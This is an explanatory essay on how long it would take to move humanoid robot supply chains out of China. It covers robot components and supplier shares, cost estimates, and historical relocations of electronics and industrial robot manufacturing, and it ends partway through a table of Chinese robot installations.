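# How long it would take to move robot supply chains out of China

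## What a robot is made of and where its parts come from

A humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine, with arms, hands and usually legs, meant for physical work in places where people also work. Chinese companies make most of the humanoids now on sale, and nearly every developer elsewhere needs important components from China or other parts of Asia, according to Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025). The United States and its allies would like to know how quickly they could make these machines themselves. Moving production back to the country that buys the product is called reshoring, and moving it to an allied country is called friend-shoring. The usual estimate is that either would take a decade or more for robots.

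Estimates of that kind often rest on figures for a single material. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* that establishing high-volume production of rare-earth magnets in the United States would take five to ten years. Wccftech's news story *Morgan Stanley* reports the bank's view that lead times for new rare-earth factories are approaching 20 years. These figures may well be right for magnets, but a humanoid also contains dozens of gearboxes, a computer, a battery and a set of sensors, whose makers operate in different countries and face different obstacles. Whether the claim holds for robots depends on which of these parts have to move and what counts as moving them.

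### The parts of a humanoid

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides every robot's hardware into five systems: structure, actuators, power, computing and sensors. A humanoid's structure is a light frame, typically of aluminium alloy or carbon fibre, with 20 to 30 independent joint movements. An actuator drives each movement. A battery of two to four kilowatt-hours supplies the power. One or more powerful computers run the AI models, while many small controllers operate individual joints. The sensors include cameras, a device that detects tilt and acceleration, and gauges for force and touch.

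Actuators account for the largest share of a robot's bill of materials, the list of its parts and their costs. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) puts that share at 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for sensors, 10 to 15 per cent for computing and control, and 5 to 10 per cent each for structure and battery. The bill currently totals $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, against a widely cited long-term target of less than $20,000.

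Actuators cost so much partly because a humanoid needs so many. Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing, has 28 in its body and another 50 in its third-generation hands. Robot makers also cannot order them from a catalogue. McKinsey finds no equivalent of an engine supplier for humanoids, and each leading project has designed its own actuators, which is one reason several American firms now make them in-house. VerWey writes that suppliers make many different products, but only hundreds or at most thousands of each, so they never reach the volumes at which costs fall.

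### How an actuator works

The battery supplies a steady voltage. A small board of power electronics, called the drive, uses transistors to switch that supply rapidly on and off and feed it to the motor's coils in sequence, which produces a rotating magnetic field. Permanent magnets on the rotor, the part of the motor that spins, follow the field around. Because these magnets provide their own field without using electricity, a motor that has them gives more torque (turning force) for its weight and for the current it draws. Weight matters more in a robot than in most machines because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow and wrist along with whatever the hand is carrying. The strongest permanent magnets in common use are made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron.

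A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so a gearbox connects the two. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the gearbox divides the motor's speed by 100 and, ignoring friction, multiplies its torque by 100.

Many humanoid joints use a strain-wave gear, or harmonic drive, for this. An oval plug on the motor shaft sits inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its outer rim. The plug stretches the cup into an oval, so that its teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, for example 202 against 200. As the plug turns, the points of contact move around the ring, and each full turn of the motor shifts the cup back by two teeth. The motor must therefore turn 100 times to turn the joint once. The gear is compact, and because many teeth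 mesh at the same time it has almost no play, which lets a robot place its hand accurately at the end of a long arm.

The same design makes the part hard to manufacture. Its steel cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor, thousands of times a minute, and must not crack or lose its shape. McKinsey notes that production needs dedicated tooling, precise measuring equipment and long qualification, in which a customer tests and approves a supplier's part and production line before buying in volume. Makers of the part cannot add capacity as quickly as electronics makers can.

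Some joints, especially in the legs, need a straight push instead of a twist. In these joints, the motor turns a planetary roller screw, which is a threaded shaft surrounded by smaller threaded rollers inside a nut. Each turn of the shaft moves the nut a fixed distance, called the lead. With a five-millimetre lead, one newton-metre of torque produces a push of about 1,250 newtons before friction, roughly the weight of 130 kilograms. The more common ball screw works the same way but uses steel balls instead of rollers. Rollers can bear heavier loads because they touch the thread over a larger area.

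The remaining part is the encoder, a sensor that measures the angle of the joint or the motor shaft. The drive compares this angle with the target angle set by the computer and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. To stay upright, a humanoid has to do this for 20 to 40 main actuators at once, often a thousand or more times a second.

A factory arm works on the same principles but has fewer, heavier parts. According to VerWey's comparison, it has six or seven high-precision motors, a fixed base, rigid steel and aluminium links, mains power instead of a battery, and few sensors beyond the encoders. Larger arms usually have cycloidal gearboxes, in which an off-centre disc rolls inside a ring of pins. These are tougher than strain-wave gears, and McKinsey considers them easier to make in quantity. Because the arm does repetitive work in a fenced-off cell, it doesn't need most of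 the force sensors, balance control and onboard computing that make a humanoid difficult to build.

### Who makes them

For four of the components inside an actuator, McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* estimates how the world's production capacity divides between countries:

| Part | China | Next largest | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3% | 4% |
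| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15% | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | 35% |

Magnets differ from the other three parts because a country that wanted them from outside China would have to build an industry almost from scratch. China is the largest single producer of the other three, but two allied countries together have somewhat more capacity. That capacity may already be in use for cars and machinery, and it may not be suitable for humanoids as it stands. Still, a country that wanted bearings or encoders from outside China would be expanding an existing industry.

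China's position in robot parts comes in large part from making electric cars, which use the same kinds of motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics. McKinsey notes that these parts already have tooling and experienced suppliers. No larger industry supports the production of force and touch sensors in this way, in China or anywhere else.

Japan is strongest in precision gears. *Sinew*, an essay on robot supply chains from The Body Problem, estimates that the Harmonic Drive group holds roughly 85 per cent of the world market for strain-wave gears. The group has factories in Japan, Germany and Massachusetts. Another Japanese firm, Nabtesco, supplies nearly 60 per cent of the gearboxes for medium and large factory robots, according to SemiAnalysis.

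Servo motors, which combine a motor with its encoder and control circuit, have no dominant producer. Yaskawa and Panasonic of Japan and Siemens and Bosch of Germany are among the leaders, and the American firm Rockwell has about 7 per cent of the market. German companies also make most of the grippers for the ends of factory arms. McKinsey names Bosch Rexroth of Germany, THK of Japan and Hiwin of Taiwan as suppliers of linear guides, the rails along which parts slide, and SKF of Sweden as a supplier of roller screws. Taiwan's larger contribution is making advanced chips. Most humanoid makers buy computers designed in the United States, above all Nvidia's Jetson modules. The American firm ATI Industrial Automation is one of the few suppliers of sensors that measure force and torque along all six axes.

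Sources disagree about which of these parts are scarce. McKinsey's list of likely bottlenecks includes strain-wave gears, roller screws, suitable linear guides, magnets, and force and touch sensors. VerWey reports a shorter list from financial analysts, with only roller screws, touch sensors and six-axis torque sensors. The omission that matters most for relocation is the strain-wave gear, and it is probably explained by the rise of a Chinese supplier, Leaderdrive. SemiAnalysis credits Leaderdrive with 90 per cent of the Chinese market for these gears within 14 years of its founding in 2003. The Body Problem cites much lower estimates, of 30 per cent or somewhat more, and warns that sources define the market differently. The lower estimates are easier to believe, because Harmonic Drive could hardly hold 85 per cent of the world market if Leaderdrive held 90 per cent of China's, the largest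 robot market. On either figure, it took a newcomer well over a decade to learn to make one of the most difficult parts of a robot and sell it in volume.

China itself depends on imported parts. According to The Body Problem, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November 2025 that China bought about 70 per cent of its precision actuators and about 90 per cent of its ball screws from Japanese and European suppliers. This seems at first to conflict with the view of a partner at the consultancy Bain, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that 50 to 70 per cent of the world's expertise in manufacturing and core components for humanoids is in China.

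Supplier tiers explain much of the discrepancy. A tier 1 supplier sells to the robot's maker, a tier 2 supplier sells to tier 1, and so on down to the raw materials. Chinese financial reporting and analysts' enquiries suggest that Tesla gets actuator assemblies for Optimus from two Chinese tier 1 firms, Sanhua and Tuopu, which buy many of their precision parts from Japan and Europe. The same actuator therefore counts as Chinese if it is classified by its direct supplier, but as partly Japanese or European if it is classified by the origin of its parts. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expects Beijing to try to replace foreign components, software and machine tools with Chinese ones.

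### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

According to an often-repeated comparison, the parts for a second-generation Optimus cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) takes these figures from McKinsey, which was citing another analysis. *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026), from the investment newsletter Trader Joe, quotes almost the same figures, attributes them to Morgan Stanley's research and dates them to 2025.

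The two totals most likely come from Morgan Stanley's long report on humanoids of 29 April 2025. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025), a news account from that day, reports the bank's analysts as saying that components made in China cost roughly a third as much as those from other regions. That is consistent with the totals, since $46,000 is 35 per cent of $131,000. The full report is available only to clients. The public summary says there are few American alternatives for screws, reducers (gearboxes), motors and batteries, but it doesn't include the two totals or the prices behind them.

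The two figures are bill-of-materials costs for the same kind of robot, one with Chinese suppliers and one without. They leave out the cost of building factories and training workers, and they reflect prices at the tiny volumes of 2025. Some of the $85,000 difference is therefore due to small scale and would shrink if suppliers outside China had large orders. We can't tell how much it would shrink without part-by-part prices.

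If McKinsey's cost shares apply to this robot, the actuators in the $46,000 version cost between about $18,000 and $28,000. Actuators from outside China would have to cost four to six times as much to account for the whole cost gap between the two versions. That seems high for parts in which Japan and Germany are strong, so other components probably cost more as well.

Other estimates show a smaller cost difference in the same direction. SemiAnalysis calculates that a small factory arm, modelled on a popular Danish design, costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The $46,000 figure is also not a reliable price for current robots, even with Chinese suppliers. Counterpoint Research expects the third version of Optimus, which has much more elaborate hands, to cost over $60,000 to manufacture in the second half of 2026, although its main suppliers are expanding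 in China as well as overseas. Analysts interviewed by Luna Sun for the *South China Morning Post* doubted that Tesla could reach its $20,000 target without China's supply chain.

An Optimus with no Chinese suppliers could be priced, which means that most of its parts were already for sale elsewhere in 2025. A threefold price is a serious obstacle to selling robots, but it would delay the move out of China only if nobody would pay it while the new suppliers grew.

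### Four layers that can move separately

China dominates the final assembly of humanoids, the stage in which workers put finished parts together into the product. Chelsea Sun (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's finding that Chinese manufacturers made up to 90 per cent of the 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. TrendForce expects a Chinese share of nearly 70 per cent of production in 2026 (*Humanoid Robots Part 2*, 2026). The United States imports its factory robots mainly from other countries. Almost 65 per cent of American robotics imports come from Japan, Germany and South Korea and only 4.2 per cent from China, according to trade data from a manufacturers' association cited in The Body Problem.

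The second layer is components, which include motors, gears, screws, sensors and boards, and the shares vary from part to part. The third is materials. According to McKinsey, China mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and does about 90 per cent of the refining and magnet processing. Its export licensing has already disrupted supplies. The last layer is the machines that make the parts, such as the grinders that finish gear teeth and bearing surfaces. China relies on foreign firms for many of these machines. The Body Problem reports that Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens hold 69 per cent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machine tools. The United States ranked fourth in the world in machine tool production in 2024, with $7.1 billion, but 25th of 29 countries relative to the size of its economy.

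A firm can move one stage of production out of China and leave the others there. For example, it can assemble robots in Texas with Chinese actuators, or make actuators in Ohio with Chinese magnets. SemiAnalysis complains that American origin rules make the remaining dependence on China easy to miss, since a product may count as American after enough processing even when its core components came from China.

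### Three ways to date a move

So the length of a relocation depends heavily on which event counts as its end. The earliest is the first-unit date, when a new plant makes its first saleable product. Companies like to announce this date, and it may come only months after the decision to move if the parts arrive ready-made. The next is the half-output date, when half of the units that China used to make for a given market are made elsewhere. Reaching it requires a full ramp-up, the period from a plant's first saleable unit until it reaches its planned output and quality.

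Domestic value added is the value a country itself adds to a product, excluding the parts it imports. A relocation's half-value date, usually the last date to arrive, is when other countries are adding half of the value that China used to add.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a robot contains $46,000 of parts, all Chinese, and costs another $6,000 to assemble and test. If its maker moves all assembly to the United States, the first-unit and half-output dates have both passed, but only $6,000 of the $52,000 has moved, or about 12 per cent. Suppose the maker then builds the $23,000 of actuators there too. Their magnets, gears and bearings, worth $10,000, still come from China, so this moves only another $13,000 and brings the total to 37 per cent. The maker's suppliers would also have to move for the total to reach half.

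The calculations should use the old Chinese prices throughout. Otherwise, if American workers took twice as long to assemble the robot, the extra cost would be counted as progress in moving the industry.

All three dates are based on where the work happens, not on who owns the factory. In February 2026, Thailand's investment board approved plans by five Chinese suppliers to Optimus to build component plants there. When those plants open, their output will count as having left China, even though Chinese companies will still control it and many of the engineers who know how to make it will presumably still be Chinese.

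## How electronics manufacturing moved to China

Between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, companies moved most of the world's production of computers and phones to China. People usually say this took fifteen years, and those who doubt that robot manufacturing could leave China quickly often have this history in mind. Like the estimates for robots, the figure combines layers of production that moved at very different speeds.

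Computer manufacturing spread from the United States to other parts of Asia before much of it moved to China, according to *Offshoring and Outsourcing in the PC Industry* (Dedrick and Kraemer, 2009). IBM bought components for its first personal computer from Taiwanese companies in the early 1980s, the disk-drive maker Seagate moved production to Singapore a year after its founding, and American brands turned to Taiwanese manufacturers for their notebook computers in the 1990s. By 1990 the Asia-Pacific region made 41 per cent of the world's computer hardware, but China made only 0.4 per cent. China's share rose to 1.9 per cent in 1995, 7.3 per cent in 2000, 24.3 per cent in 2004 and 32.4 per cent in 2005. Most of that rise came between 2000 and 2005, when the combined share of Japan, the United States and Taiwan fell by 21 percentage points.

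Foreigners owned much of this new industry. Wholly or partly foreign-owned companies accounted for about 84 per cent of China's $142 billion of electronics exports in 2003, according to Yang's *The Taiwanese Notebook Computer Production Network in China* (2006).

### Apple's route to Shenzhen

Apple was one of the last computer makers to give up its own factories. In the mid-1990s it still built machines in California and Colorado for North America, in Ireland for Europe and in Singapore for Asia. Its rivals had handed assembly to contract manufacturers, which make products for other companies to sell, and were cutting prices month after month. In early 1996 Apple was selling computers below cost. It came close to bankruptcy and had to sell the Colorado factory, as the journalist Patrick McGee recounts in WBUR's *Did Apple empower China?* (2025). Most of what follows about Apple comes from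 McGee's account. His book *Apple in China* draws on interviews with more than 200 people who had worked for the company.

The contractors at first copied Apple's arrangement of one plant per continent. LG built the translucent iMac in South Korea, its home country, and added production in Wales and Mexico as orders grew. Apple's second supplier, the Taiwanese firm Foxconn, started in China and added plants in the Czech Republic and California. This let Apple compare similar work across regions, and McGee told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that China beat the other regions on cost and efficiency for several years in a row. By 2003 Apple had effectively given up on the other regions, although some Czech production lasted until about 2010.

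Taiwan was more important to Apple than China for much of this period, but it was too small to supply everything Apple needed. To build one iMac that was especially hard to manufacture, Apple's suppliers in Taiwan had to bring in workers from the Philippines and use a video-recorder factory in Malaysia, and engineers carried parts by hand on flights between five or six countries. The industrial district around Shenzhen could provide the workers, factories and parts within driving distance.

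According to McGee, Apple made nothing in China in 1999 and virtually everything there ten years later. The first-unit date was around 2000, and the half-output date had probably passed by 2003. The move was quick, but Apple sold only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's personal computers at the time, so it had little production to relocate. The enormous volumes came later with the iPhone, which never had to be relocated to China because Apple started assembling it there. iPhone sales rose from 5 million in 2007 to 230 million in 2015, McGee says in the Hoover Institution's *How iPhones Built A Superpower With Patrick McGee* (2025).

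### Machines, engineers and $55 billion a year

In the early 2000s China offered Apple speed and plenty of workers, but not much technical skill, so Apple supplied that itself. Its designers drew parts that no factory knew how to make, and its manufacturing engineers then flew from California to suppliers, installed machines and worked out the process with the suppliers' staff.

McGee's favourite example is the iPhone's screen. The phone that Steve Jobs showed to the public in January 2007 had a plastic screen, which scratched, and Apple replaced it with glass before the phone went on sale six months later. The American firm Corning made the glass, and Apple's engineers slept for weeks in a Shenzhen factory owned by a company called Lens while they developed a method to cut, shape and temper it.

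A year later Apple changed how it made laptops. Computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal to a programmed shape, were mostly used to make prototypes. Apple decided to use them to mass-produce the aluminium bodies of its products, and bought more than 10,000 in a single year. McGee gives a price of $500,000 to $1 million each, so the machines would have cost $5 billion or more at full price, though he doesn't know what discount Apple got. Apple also agreed to buy the Japanese firm Fanuc's entire output of such machines for years to come. The machines went to China, but much of the industry that builds them stayed in Japan and Germany.

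Apple also helped spread its suppliers' new skills, without quite meaning to. It redesigned its phones so often that a supplier could suddenly lose Apple's orders, so it told suppliers to get no more than half of their sales from Apple. Lens and other suppliers went on to use the same skills to supply Chinese phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi.

McGee's best-known figure is that Apple was investing $55 billion a year in China by 2015. The number comes from Apple's own study of its supply chain, and Apple had a strong reason to want it to be large. Chinese state television had attacked the company in March 2013, and Apple needed to show how much it was already contributing because it feared that Beijing would ban its products or force it into joint ventures.

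The total includes machinery, most of it in factories that other companies own, and the wages of workers in training. McGee told ChinaTalk that China treats the cost of training people for a new production line as investment for the first 18 to 24 months. A carmaker can claim this only occasionally because a model runs for about seven years, but Apple changed its products every year, so it could claim wages almost continuously. McGee concedes that it is debatable whether all of this is investment, but notes that Beijing accepted it. The total was about 22 per cent of Apple's revenue that year. It is a fair indication of how much money passed through the training system, but it isn't the cost of building factories.

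The claim that Apple has trained 28 million Chinese workers is harder to interpret. Open Forum's *How Apple built China*, a review of the book by a former China director of the Asian Development Bank, says this happened over two decades, which works out at about 1.4 million people a year. Neither the review nor McGee's interviews explain what counts as training. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, has said that about three million people assemble its products in China in any given year, and many of them stay for only about 12 weeks. Ordinary turnover on the assembly lines could therefore account for all 28 million. Toolmakers and process engineers, who would be much harder to replace, must be a small fraction of that total.

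### Taiwan's notebook makers

The move is easier to time for notebook computers because it had a legal starting point. In 2001 Taiwanese firms made more than half of the world's notebooks, mainly for American and Japanese brands. Taiwan's government let them make many other computer products in China but not notebooks. Their customers were pressing them to move production there anyway. Quanta, the largest of these firms, wanted to increase its output from 2.6 million notebooks a year to more than 4 million but was struggling to find workers and land in Taiwan. One of its officials told the Taipei Times (2001) that January that the company could neither go to China nor stay out of it.

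In November the government gave way and allowed more than 120 products to be made in China, although officials feared losing the whole industry, according to the Taipei Times (2001). The table shows the share of Taiwanese firms' output made in China before and after the decision. The early figures for all hardware are from *Playing the China Card* (2016), and those for 2001 and 2002 are from DQ Channels (2002). The 2004 figures are from Yang, and the notebook shares for 2000 and 2005 are from Kawakami's *Competing for Complementarity* (2007).

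| Date | Notebooks made in China | All Taiwanese computer hardware made in China |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | banned | 14% |
| 2000 | 0% | 31% |
| 2001 | 5% | 37% |
| First half of 2002 | 24% | 51% |
| 2004 | 70% (early in the year) | over 85% (end of the year) |
| 2005 | 93% | no figure |

In April 2003, Taiwanese notebook makers expected 70 to 80 per cent of that year's shipments to come from China (Tzeng and Lang, *Taiwanese notebook makers expect 70-80% of production in China*). They therefore had half their output in China within about two years of the government's decision, and the move was almost complete after four. Nearly all the plants went to the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, Suzhou and Kunshan. By 2005 that area had more than 85 per cent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for notebooks, according to an estimate in Engineer Live (2006).

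Taiwanese firms moved production of flat-screen monitors to China just as fast. They made under 5 per cent of their flat-screen monitors there in 2000, 65 per cent in 2002 and 85 per cent in 2004, according to a cable from the American Institute in Taiwan (2005), the unofficial American embassy in Taipei.

The notebook move looks faster than it was for two reasons. First, the firms had started before the ban ended. Compal had by then been investing in China for at least five years and Quanta for about one, and the American diplomats could not tell how many firms had evaded the ban. Second, the market was growing very quickly. Taiwanese firms made about 14 million notebooks in 2001 and about 49 million in 2005. If 93 per cent of the 2005 total came from China, output there had risen by about 45 million while output elsewhere had fallen by about 10 million. More than three-quarters of what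 the new Chinese plants made was therefore additional production, not production moved from elsewhere. A firm that has to build new plants anyway can build them in another country without closing a working factory, which isn't possible in an industry with flat sales.

### Why a whole cluster could move in four years

Yang found that 36 of the 57 main Taiwanese makers of notebook components had invested in China before 2001, ahead of the notebook makers. They had followed manufacturers of other products that the ban didn't cover, such as motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers. When the notebook makers arrived, they could buy from many of the same companies as before.

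By keeping their existing suppliers, the Taiwanese firms also avoided much of the slow work of approving new ones. A notebook maker had to compensate its customers for defects and earned margins of only 5 or 6 per cent, so an unknown supplier was a serious risk. The brands chose or approved many of the components themselves. One manager told Yang that Taiwanese suppliers would change an order at once on a spoken request, while foreign companies wanted a signed agreement.

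Production of the most valuable parts didn't need to move. Between 70 and 80 per cent of a notebook's components, including its processor, memory and hard disk, came from Japanese, South Korean and American companies. These companies charged the same price wherever the buyer's factory was, and could deliver to Shanghai as easily as to Taipei.

Most of the engineers also did not have to move at first. Kawakami (2008) explains in *Exploiting the Modularity of Value Chains* that from the mid-1990s Intel gave notebook makers model circuit designs and detailed instructions along with its chips, so much of the electrical engineering was available in writing. Fitting hot components into a thin, light case still took experience that engineers could not easily write down. That work stayed in Taiwan, where Dell and HP set up design centres of 300 to 500 engineers each, close to their manufacturers.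 Taiwanese managers could also supervise the Chinese plants in person, in a language they shared with the staff.

By 2005, manufacturers had moved mainly assembly to China, along with production of some of the simpler parts. All twelve Taiwanese notebook makers that Yang examined owned their Chinese operations outright, and they bought almost nothing from Chinese companies except packaging. In a cost breakdown from the early 2000s, labour, electricity and similar costs made up $15 of the $666 cost of making a notebook in China and flying it to the customer.

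Most notebook production has long stayed in China. In 2024 the research firm TrendForce expected only about 12 per cent of notebooks to come from outside China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Anxious China, Now Leaving... Where Are Samsung and Apple's 'Laptop Factories' Going?*.

### When the parts followed

The economist Yuqing Xing has measured the same gap for phones by working out which country's companies supplied each part in the iPhone's bill of materials. In *How the iPhone Widens US Trade Deficits with China* (2011), Xing found that China added $6.50 to the value of each iPhone 3G, which went on sale in 2008. That was less than 4 per cent of the $179 the phone was worth when it left China, but trade statistics recorded the full amount as Chinese.

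Xing repeated the exercise for the iPhone X, released in November 2017. By then Chinese companies contributed about 25 per cent of the value added, and companies from Japan, South Korea and other economies about 45 per cent (Xing 2019, *How the iPhone Widens the US Trade Deficit with China*). The Chinese part was $104 of a production cost of about $409 (Xing, *How the iPhone widens the US trade deficit with China*, VoxEU).

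Nearly all of this increase must have come from parts rather than better-paid assembly. *Misrepresentations About International Trade* (2025) estimates that Apple still pays Foxconn only about $14 to assemble an iPhone that contains about $550 of components. Many of the iPhone's suppliers were outside China when production began. As volumes rose, Apple wanted them in the same districts as the assembly plants, to save time and avoid customs. Meanwhile, Chinese firms such as Lens were learning to make more of the phone.

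Xing's percentages probably understate how much of the work took place in China, especially in the early years, because they depend on who owned the supplier. In *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (2015), Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick wrote that they knew of no Chinese suppliers to the early iPhone, but that foreign-owned factories in China did the final processing of batteries, touchscreens and many other components. Counting the value added in those factories as Chinese would raise the first figure above 4 per cent and make the rise to 25 per cent less steep.

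Even so, parts production moved to China much more slowly than assembly. Chinese suppliers needed about nine years to go from almost nothing to a quarter of the iPhone's value, and they reached that level about 14 years after Apple had settled on China. By this measure, they still supplied less than half of the value in 2017.

Fifteen years is much too long an estimate for final assembly. The notebook makers took about four years to move, and Apple took about seven, even counting from its 1996 crisis. The Taiwanese hardware industry as a whole went from 14 per cent of its production in China to over 85 per cent in nine years. Fifteen years is too short for parts made by Chinese companies, so the figure works only as a rough average of the two.

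### What drove the move

Low wages, the standard explanation for the move, saved less than one might expect. In Yang's comparison, moving a notebook from Taiwan to China cut labour, electricity and similar costs from $30 to $15 and made the components $6 cheaper, but air freight cost $9 more. The net saving was $12 on a total of $678, or 1.8 per cent. That still mattered to a firm with a margin of 5 per cent, and it mattered more once competitors had it, because a manufacturer that stayed in Taiwan would have had to match their prices without it. Margins kept falling after the move, to below 5 per cent by late 2004 according to the Taipei Times (2004), which suggests that the brands took most of the saving.

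For Apple, the number of workers and how quickly they would come and go mattered at least as much as their pay. Its contractors make most of a year's iPhones in the months after September, so they need hundreds of thousands of extra people for about 12 weeks and then have little for them to do. China had some 220 million migrant workers who moved between cities and factories. Many didn't settle, because people registered in the countryside had no right to welfare or to schools for their children in the cities. McGee doubts that any other country could have supplied so many people on those terms.

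Local officials helped arrange all this because their careers depended partly on factory growth. They competed to offer tax exemptions, duty-free zones, roads and help with recruitment. When a national law limited temporary workers to 10 per cent of a factory's staff in the mid-2010s, local governments didn't enforce it. Apple found that hundreds of its suppliers' factories were over the limit, some with 50 or 80 per cent. Factories also went up faster than safety and environmental rules would have allowed in the United States. One visiting Apple executive found workers making iPods on a finished second floor while the rest of the building was still bare steel.

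These incentives may have influenced where in China companies built plants more than whether they built there at all. Some notebook computer suppliers later moved inland to Chongqing and Chengdu for tax breaks. After most of the breaks had expired, they began considering a return to the coast, according to DIGITIMES's *Notebook supply chain mulling shift back to production plants in China*.

The effect of China's entry to the World Trade Organization is harder to assess, because China joined in December 2001, a month after Taiwan lifted its ban on making notebooks there. Entry can't have started the move, because Taiwanese firms had already doubled the Chinese share of their hardware output between 1995 and 2000, and Apple's contractors were working in Shenzhen by 2000. According to Kawakami, Taiwanese firms made 45 per cent of their motherboards in China in 2000 but none of their notebooks.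 By 2005 the shares were 92 and 93 per cent. The ban is the obvious reason why notebooks started so far behind, and its removal explains how they caught up. WTO membership may have helped both products to reach 90 per cent, but so may other changes in China.

China's share of desktop computer production rose only from 45 to 58 per cent over the same five years, although desktop makers faced the same wages and trade rules as notebook makers. Dedrick and Kraemer explain that desktops are bulky, heavy and cheap for their size. Manufacturers therefore built the basic unit in China, shipped it by sea and finished it near the customer, while they could fly a complete notebook anywhere. A humanoid robot is closer to a desktop in size and weight but much more valuable, so freight costs should matter less in deciding where to assemble it.

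The last cause was that suppliers attracted other suppliers, because each one that arrived made the area more useful to the next. In *China's supply chain*, Goldberg describes a company that wanted to make a product in the United States but found that its contractor had no experience with one necessary tool. Finding the tool and people who could run it took months. Goldberg writes that a dozen firms in Shenzhen specialise in that tool and could deliver it the next day with a crew.

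McGee thinks "there is no architect" behind the move to China, although Tim Cook often gets the credit for planning Apple's part in it. Hundreds of suppliers separately compared China with places such as Singapore and chose China, and Apple followed them. Chinese officials tried to speed up the move and Taiwanese officials tried for a while to hold part of it back, but nobody coordinated the suppliers or gave them a deadline. Each firm waited until it had its own reason to go, so the move may have taken longer than it would have under a common plan.

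## How robot making moved from the United States to Japan and then to China

Apple and the Taiwanese notebook makers moved their own production to China. By contrast, the making of industrial robots, which are programmable arms for factory work, moved twice because companies in a new country learned to build them, sold them mainly to factories at home for years, and eventually outsold the companies that had started the industry.

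### From Connecticut to Japan

In 1954, the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a machine that could repeat movements an operator had taught it. Devol and the engineer Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation in Connecticut to make it. General Motors, their first customer, used a prototype in a die-casting plant in New Jersey.

Japan was more interested in robots than the United States was. About 700 executives came to hear Engelberger speak in Tokyo in 1966, according to Kawasaki Robotics' company history, *The Kawasaki Robot Story* (2018), while a similar talk in the United States drew a handful. Japanese carmakers were growing fast and couldn't find enough workers.

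Kawasaki Aircraft wanted a new product because its textile machinery business was shrinking. Unimation had drawn up a shortlist of seven possible Japanese partners, mostly electrical firms, and Kawasaki wasn't on it. But Kawasaki could machine spinning pumps to within micrometres, and the valves in Unimation's hydraulic robot needed the same skill. The two companies signed a licence in October 1968. Kawasaki sent three engineers to Unimation to learn production while colleagues in Japan studied a sample machine. Kawasaki finished its first robot in May 1969, seven months after signing the licence. The robot cost 12 million yen, about 33 years' starting salary for a Japanese graduate.

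Japanese makers then sold almost entirely at home for a decade. They exported 4 per cent of their output between 1977 and 1980, but 28 per cent in 1984, according to the Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987). The government paid for research, lent money cheaply and gave tax breaks to companies that bought or leased robots. Large home sales brought costs down and exposed faults before exports grew.

Japanese robots were also simpler. The historian Chris Miller quotes an American government report commissioned in 1983, which found that early American robots were complex and expensive and often needed maintenance. Many Japanese models had started as machines that manufacturers built for one job in their own factories. Some of Japan's apparent lead arose because Japan counted simple fixed-sequence machines as robots, while the USITC, the American trade commission, did not.

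American companies increasingly bought basic arms from Japan and added software and cameras. Fortune (1987) reported that General Motors formed a joint venture with Fanuc in 1982 after failing to find a suitable American partner. The venture, GMFanuc, became the largest seller of robots in the United States but imported most of its machinery from Japan, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Some component production also moved to Japan. The Californian firm Adept built its arms around a new type of motor from a single supplier. In 1986 the Japanese company NSK bought that supplier and moved all its manufacturing to Japan, and Adept ended up making the motors under a Japanese licence.

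Unimation lasted less than thirty years as an American company. Westinghouse bought it in the early 1980s, Kawasaki ended its partnership with Unimation in 1986 to develop its own robots, and Westinghouse sold Unimation to the Swiss firm Stäubli in 1988, according to a timeline from California State University, Chico. Cincinnati Milacron, the last independent American maker of heavy robots, sold out to the Swiss-based group ABB after its share of the business fell from 75 to 10 per cent, Time reported. Adept remained American until Omron of Japan bought it in 2015, according to Asian Robotics Review.

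The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* shows that most of the loss came late. American-made shipments fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to about $150 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. If exports are ignored, imports rose from 28 to 55 per cent of the combined total, and the department itself put the 1989 share at 62.7 per cent at least. The half-output date was therefore around 1988, nearly twenty years after Kawasaki's first robot. The industry was very small, with the surviving American producers employing 1,345 people and investing $6.5 million in 1989.

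### Chinese factories bought robots before Chinese firms could make them

China's rise in robot making began with demand from its own factories. They bought 22,577 robots from foreign makers in 2011 and about 23,000 in 2012, according to the CoRo Blog. These totals come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, which did not include Chinese makers until its figures for 2013. China was the world's largest robot market by 2013.

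| Year | Robots installed in China | China's share of world installations | Chinese makers' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23,000 (foreign makers only) | 14% | not counted |
| 2013 | 37,000 | 21% | 25% |
| 2015 | 67,000 | 26% | 31% |
| 2017 | 138,000 | 36% | 25% |
| 2020 | 168,000 | no figure | 27% |
| 2023 | about 276,000 | 51% | 47% |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 54% | 57% |
| 2025 | 354,000 | 59% | 55% |

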